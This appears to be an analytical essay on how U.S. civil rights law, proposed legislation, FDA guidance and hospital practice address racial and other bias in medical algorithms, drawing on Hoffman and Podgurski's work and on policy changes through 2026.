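In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed the attorney general to begin repealing or amending any agency's Title VI regulations that provided for such liability. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. That change applied to organizations that the Justice Department funds, so HHS's rules for hospitals stayed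 in place for the time being.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 Section 1557 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. HHS said in a June 2026 Federal Register notice that the decision voided the rule's provisions only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, and that the rest remained in force. Section 92.210 was still in the regulations in mid-July.

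HHS then ended disparate impact liability under its Title VI regulation, in a final rule announced on July 23, 2026, and effective immediately. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary from an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment. The rule removed the provision Hoffman and Podgurski relied on, which banned "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. It was limited to Title VI and did not amend section 92.210.

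Even so, it may weaken section 92.210. That section bans discrimination through algorithms without specifying whether unintended effects count. HHS also states in the same regulation that Section 1557 must not give people less protection than Title VI and its regulations do. As long as the Title VI regulations covered disparate impact, patients had a good argument that Section 1557 must cover it too. That argument has now lost its basis for race, color and national origin.

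Lawyers disagree about how much patients have lost. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) called the Justice Department's repeal "more academic than practical", because private plaintiffs could not bring these cases anyway. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, said the repeal created "a profound enforcement gap". In health care, the government's role was more important because only it could enforce the regulation. But Hoffman and Podgurski had found no government AI case, so patients mainly lost the possibility of one. Their warning that enforcement would follow political priorities has proved correct.

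### The Justice Department's reasons and Hoffman's

The Supreme Court has held that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) therefore argues first that an agency that bans unintended effects is banning something Congress allowed. In *Sandoval* the court assumed that such regulations were valid without deciding the question. The department's argument is a serious objection to the old regulations, but not to Hoffman's proposal, because she is asking Congress to change the statute.

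The department's constitutional argument would also apply to a new statute. An organization can be liable for a disparity it does not know about, so it has to study its results by race. To be safe, it may then adjust its decisions until the numbers balance, which means treating people differently because of their race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids this unless it survives strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it. HHS gave a similar reason in July 2026, and its civil rights director said the agency would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

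Hoffman and Podgurski favor disparate impact claims because a law against intentional discrimination will rarely apply to an algorithm whose makers did not foresee its effects, even though those effects harm patients just as much.

The care-management algorithm is a good test of the disagreement. Discovering the bias required comparing Black and White patients, but the remedy was to predict illness instead of cost for everyone, so no patient would gain or lose a place because of race. The Justice Department's objection would be much stronger against a hospital that reserved places for Black patients or added points to their scores. Hoffman's business necessity defense also protects a hospital whose algorithm improves care, although a cautious hospital might still balance its numbers by race to avoid an expensive lawsuit.

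### Is a race adjustment now riskier than a neutral proxy?

A medical algorithm that adjusts for race is probably illegal, because it uses race openly. A patient who challenged the old kidney stone score would not need statistics to show that it treated Black patients differently, since the formula gave 3 points to everyone else. The Supreme Court has held that Title VI bars federally funded programs from using racial classifications that would be unconstitutional if a government used them. Private individuals can sue to enforce that ban, and *Sandoval* does not bar these suits. In their discussion of intentional discrimination, Hoffman and Podgurski do not argue that a race adjustment is itself a racial classification.

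The hospital could answer that accurate diagnosis is a compelling purpose and that the developers meant no harm. Under disparate impact law, accuracy might be a sufficient defense. Under strict scrutiny, the hospital would also have to show that it could not get accurate results without using race. That would be difficult where a formula without race performs about as well, as with kidney function and kidney stones, and easier for the cancer equation that became less accurate without race. Judges may also see a medical estimate differently from a university admissions decision, and HHS did not mention clinical formulas when it announced its new rule.

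The Biden administration was also wary of race adjustments. In its 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights called race a "more suspect" input than age, which is more likely to have a clinical basis. A hospital that still uses a race-adjusted formula therefore has reason to worry under either administration's approach.

A neutral proxy such as cost is harder for a patient to challenge in court than a race adjustment, even though the cost proxy produced the best-documented bias in Hoffman's essay and the evidence that race adjustments cause harm is much thinner. Under Title VI, the patient must prove intent, and the developers of the care-management algorithm had left race out of it. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. But a disparity that arose from a poor choice of what to predict is weak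 evidence of a motive.

Correcting such a bias could also carry a small legal risk. The Justice Department has argued that using neutral traits as "proxies" for race can be discrimination, though Dorsey & Whitney point out that it will have to prove intent in those cases too. A hospital should face little legal risk if it replaced cost with illness because illness is the better measure of need, but it might invite a complaint if it announced that it was doing so to enroll more Black patients.

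## What does she ask of Congress, developers, hospitals and clinicians?

Besides a right for patients to sue, Hoffman asks in the essay's abstract for an Algorithmic Accountability Act and for attention to fairness at every stage of designing and using medical AI. She does not explain there what either would involve. Most of the detail comes from the Yale article, in which Hoffman and Podgurski discuss the Algorithmic Accountability Act bill and go through the work of developers and health-care providers step by step.

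### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first version in April 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules requiring companies to assess their most sensitive automated decision systems. Companies would have had to check each system and its training data for problems with accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and address any they found. This would have made companies responsible for looking for bias, rather than patients, who don't have the data.

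The bill would have applied to businesses under the FTC's authority that earned more than $50 million a year, held personal information on at least one million people or devices, or mainly traded in consumer data. Hoffman and Podgurski conclude that it would not have covered many health-care providers. A practice with 20,000 patients and $8 million in revenue, for example, would have had no duty to assess anything. Large hospitals would meet the revenue threshold, but the FTC's general authority does not extend to most nonprofits. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) lists only 222 for-profit hospitals among the 2,080 in its 2024 data.

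Critics also complained that companies had to consult outsiders only "if reasonably possible" and that the public would not have seen the results. Consumer advocates thought the FTC enforced the law too weakly, while some opponents called the bill vague or regulatory overreach. Hoffman and Podgurski want Congress to address these criticisms and to give HHS authority over all health-care providers' use of algorithms. They also suggest that the act could include a right to sue if Congress does not change the civil rights laws. The 2024 HHS rule on decision support tools achieved much of the coverage they wanted without a new statute, but it does not require hospitals to report what they find.

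The sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Wyden introduced the latest, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, that June, and it addresses several of the early criticisms. Companies would have to consult employees and representatives of affected groups "to the extent possible", report to the FTC every year, and compare a system's performance by race, sex, age, disability and other traits. The FTC would also run a public repository of information from the reports. The traits include socioeconomic status, so companies would have to look for harm to poor patients, whom civil rights law does not protect as a group. But a company could skip a comparison if it explained that the necessary data were too sensitive to collect.

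The coverage problem remains. The FTC would still write and enforce the rules, and the thresholds include $50 million in average annual receipts or $250 million in equity value, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. The FTC would also have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan, a legislation database, lists 31 sponsors for the House version of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, all Democrats. In late summer 2026, both versions were still in the committees where they had been sent a year earlier, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. A related bill also before Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, combines provisions on discrimination with evaluations before and after a system's release.

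### The Food and Drug Administration

In The Conversation, Hoffman also asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, to ensure that developers find and address bias before it approves any AI system it oversees.

In 2020 the FDA regulated some medical software but had no clear set of rules for AI. Hoffman and Podgurski describe its approach as a patchwork. The agency had approved many radiology algorithms, usually did not regulate those that hospitals built for themselves, and planned to focus on tools whose reasoning a doctor could not check. Hoffman and Podgurski do not try to settle how far the FDA's authority should extend.

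The agency has since moved somewhat closer to Hoffman's position. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI devices test them on relevant subgroups of patients and explain how they addressed bias. Guidance is not binding, however. Before this draft appeared, Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024) had described regulators' updates on assessing bias as "piecemeal and incremental" in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*.

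Even a strict FDA check would probably have missed all of Hoffman's main examples. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a medical device, including software for appointment schedules and for predicting future use of care from past insurance claims. This exclusion covers Epic's tool for predicting missed appointments and very likely the care-management algorithm. The kidney stone and heart failure scores are simple enough for a doctor to add up by hand, so they are not the opaque tools the agency meant to focus on.

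### What developers should do

Hoffman and Podgurski want developers to decide what fairness requires before they write any code. To do this, developers should consult doctors, other caregivers, data scientists, experts on discrimination and representatives of the patients whom the law protects. They should then choose specific measures of fairness and let the people they consulted test a prototype.

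The training data should represent the patients on whom doctors will use the software. The usual method is random sampling, but it can include too few members of a small group. If 1 percent of a hospital's patients belong to the group, a random sample of 2,000 patients will include about 20 members. In stratified sampling, the developer samples each group separately, and could take 400 patients from the small group and 1,600 from everyone else.

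Before release, developers should test the software on a different set of patients and calculate the results separately for protected groups, because an overall figure can hide a failure in one group. If a tool detects a disease in 90 percent of 900 majority patients who have it but in only 60 percent of 100 minority patients who have it, its overall detection rate is still 87 percent. The tests should cover patients' outcomes and the allocation of resources as well as accuracy.

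Testing should continue after release. Experts might review a random sample of the software's uses between changes, but any change should lead to a full re-evaluation. Users also need a way to report problems. Hoffman and Podgurski say that if developers cannot repair an algorithm, providers should abandon it or use it only where it does not harm protected groups.

This is mostly good software engineering with closer attention to fairness. But developers who applied it mechanically would have missed the bias in the care-management algorithm, because its cost predictions would have passed a test that compared racial groups. To catch the bias, they would have had to question the choice of cost as the target, so the early discussion of an algorithm's purpose is the most valuable of these steps.

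Choosing which groups to compare is also difficult. Hoffman and Podgurski cite a study of 267 machine-learning practitioners in which some struggled to work out which groups mattered, and many worked on teams with no process for collecting balanced data. Comparing results by race and sex might not have exposed the fault in the Alzheimer's speech tool, because the fault depended on a patient's native language and dialect.

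### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A developer who measures everything may still have to choose between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, as in Hoffman and Podgurski's example of bank loans. This conflict can look quite different in medicine.

Suppose a care program has 300 places for 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, and 100 of the White patients and 200 of the Black patients have three or more chronic conditions. If the program treats equally sick patients alike, it accepts those 300 people, or 10 percent of the White patients and 20 percent of the Black patients. If it has to accept the same share of each group, it takes 150 from each. Fifty White patients with fewer than three conditions then get places, while 50 Black patients with three or more do not.

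Equal rates help minority applicants in the loan example but hurt Black patients here, who are sicker on average. Under Hoffman and Podgurski's definition of fairness, AI should allocate resources "proportionately to all groups", but it matters a great deal whether that means in proportion to a group's size or its needs.

Accuracy raises a similar problem. Suppose a score meets the calibration standard that Obermeyer and colleagues used, so that in every group, 60 percent of patients with a high score and 20 percent of those with a low score fall ill.

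| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a low score | 500 | 800 |
| Patients who fall ill | 400 | 280 |
| Of these, had a low score | 100 (25 percent) | 160 (57 percent) |
| Patients who stay well | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, had a high score | 200 (33 percent) | 80 (11 percent) |

A given score indicates the same risk for everyone, but it misses more than half of the patients in Group B who fall ill and only a quarter of those in Group A. This happens because illness is more common in Group A. A developer could reduce the difference by using a lower cut-off for Group B, but would then treat patients with the same risk differently.

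Hoffman and Podgurski mention a well-known example from criminal justice, software that predicted which defendants would reoffend. It wrongly labeled Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as White defendants, but its owner replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Hoffman and Podgurski's advice to report results for each group would reveal such a conflict, but developers would still have to decide which result to prefer. In medicine, the choice probably depends on how the score is used. Missing sick patients is the worse error if the score decides who gets a blood test, while false alarms matter more if it leads to surgery.

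### What hospitals and clinicians should do

Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80 percent got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic health records, according to Chang and colleagues. Hoffman and Podgurski warn that clinicians can be responsible for discrimination caused by a vendor's product. They pass on a law firm's advice to ask the vendor how it removes bias and to check whether the product has a disparate impact. They also cite Stanford researchers who want doctors to learn how a system was built, what data it was trained on and what its limits are.

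That is a lot to ask of a busy doctor. Nicholson Price, a law professor whom Hoffman and Podgurski quote, considers providers "ill suited" to judge the accuracy of opaque algorithms. But he thinks they could check a developer's expertise and whether an independent party has validated the product. Those checks seem more realistic for a small practice.

Once a tool is in use, providers should watch its results and step in as soon as they see discrimination. An algorithm that worked well at first may stop working well if the hospital's mix of patients changes.

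Hoffman and Podgurski also suggest that providers consider telling patients when they use AI. They think disclosure may be right even where the law does not require it. On the law, they rely on Glenn Cohen's analysis of informed consent, the doctrine that patients must know the risks and benefits of a treatment before agreeing to it. Cohen concludes that doctors generally have no legal duty to disclose that they used AI, just as they need not mention that they looked something up or asked a colleague. The duty might exist if a patient asks, if the AI has an unusually large role in the decision, or if its purpose is to cut costs.

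### The tool that predicted missed appointments

One example of intervention involves Epic's tool, which helped clinics double-book patients who seemed likely to miss an appointment. The tool estimated that likelihood from personal details, medical history, past use of care and features of the appointment, such as the time of day.

Suppose one patient has a 40 percent chance of missing a visit and another has a 5 percent chance. The clinic double-books the first patient's slot with someone who has a 20 percent chance of missing it, and gives the second patient a slot to themselves. The two patients sharing a slot will both turn up 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8), and the doctor will then have to see them both in the time meant for one. Because poorer patients tend to have higher estimated chances of missing a visit, they get a disproportionate share of the double-booked slots, even if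 the tool is accurate about every patient.

Hoffman and Podgurski write as though patients had already suffered these hurried visits. But according to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the original study, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found the problem before putting the tool into use. They first rebuilt the model without personal details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. Then they realized that past missed appointments would still carry much of the same information, and decided to use the predictions only to help patients attend, for example through reminders and outreach.

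So the harm was prevented in this case, which supports Hoffman's advice more than her own account suggests. Samorani, Harris and colleagues provide better evidence of the harm in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019). Using data from a large specialty clinic, they found that the best existing scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30 percent longer than other patients.

Samorani and colleagues also tried to fix the schedule. One method minimized the wait of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. It removed the racial gap in waiting times at a similar cost to the clinic, which methods that ignored race could not do. The most effective fix is therefore also the most open to legal challenge, because it uses race explicitly. Reminders and outreach avoid this problem because they do not make some patients wait longer so that others can wait less.

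They also seem to work, though not everywhere. In the 12 clinics that used the San Francisco model, missed appointments fell by an average of 9 percent from the year before, but there was no comparison group, so other changes could explain the drop. A randomized test at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, gives stronger evidence. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), staff phoned a random selection of patients who had at least a 15 percent chance of missing an appointment and offered help such as transport or a remote visit. Black patients who received calls missed 36 percent fewer appointments than Black patients who did not.

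In *Nudging New York*, an observational study of 53,149 visits at clinics for disadvantaged patients, a reminder had almost no overall effect. The strongest predictors of attendance were whether patients had an assigned provider and how far ahead they had booked. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*, from the University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center, describes a survey of 186 patients who had missed a visit. The most common reason was not knowing about the appointment, but only 22 percent gave it. A reminder can't do much for a patient who cannot get to the clinic, which may be why MetroHealth's calls, which offered practical help, did so well.

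### How many hospitals check for bias?

In the most recent national figures, from Chang and colleagues, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024. Of these, 57 percent said they had evaluated all or most of their models for bias, up from 44 percent in 2023. Another 17 percent had evaluated some or a few, and 21 percent did not know.

The increase is encouraging, and it came before the last of HHS's requirements for decision support tools took effect in May 2025. But the hospitals reported their own practices, only about half responded, and an evaluation could be anything from a thorough audit to a brief look at a vendor's marketing material.

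Hospitals may also be checking least where Hoffman's examples suggest checks are most needed. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. The care-management algorithm was a follow-up tool. The use of AI for scheduling is also growing quickly, from 51 percent of AI-using hospitals in 2023 to 67 percent in 2024.

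A hospital that wants to evaluate its AI tools thoroughly can use the framework in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024). It has 37 procedures for evaluating an existing tool and 34 for a new one, and specifies who should take part in each. Its developers included a clinician, a computer scientist, a lawyer, a project manager, a social scientist and a community representative. At Duke, a project manager and two data scientists tested a draft on an algorithm that predicts sepsis in children. The test covered only one algorithm at a major research center, and the project manager found the framework manageable but said it demanded substantial effort.

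Sendak and colleagues, who belong to the same partnership, say that most health-care organizations may be unable to obtain the staff, skills and data systems needed for such assessments. The partnership had earlier interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, without reaching a consensus on how to assess an AI product's effect on health inequities. Hoffman and Podgurski's advice to remain vigilant is sound, but when they gave it, hospitals had little practical guidance on how to follow it, and small hospitals may still be unable to afford the work. Healthcare Dive reports on a study that found hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models locally. Paige Nong, who led the study, has suggested technical support like that provided by the regional centers the federal government set up to help medical practices adopt electronic records.
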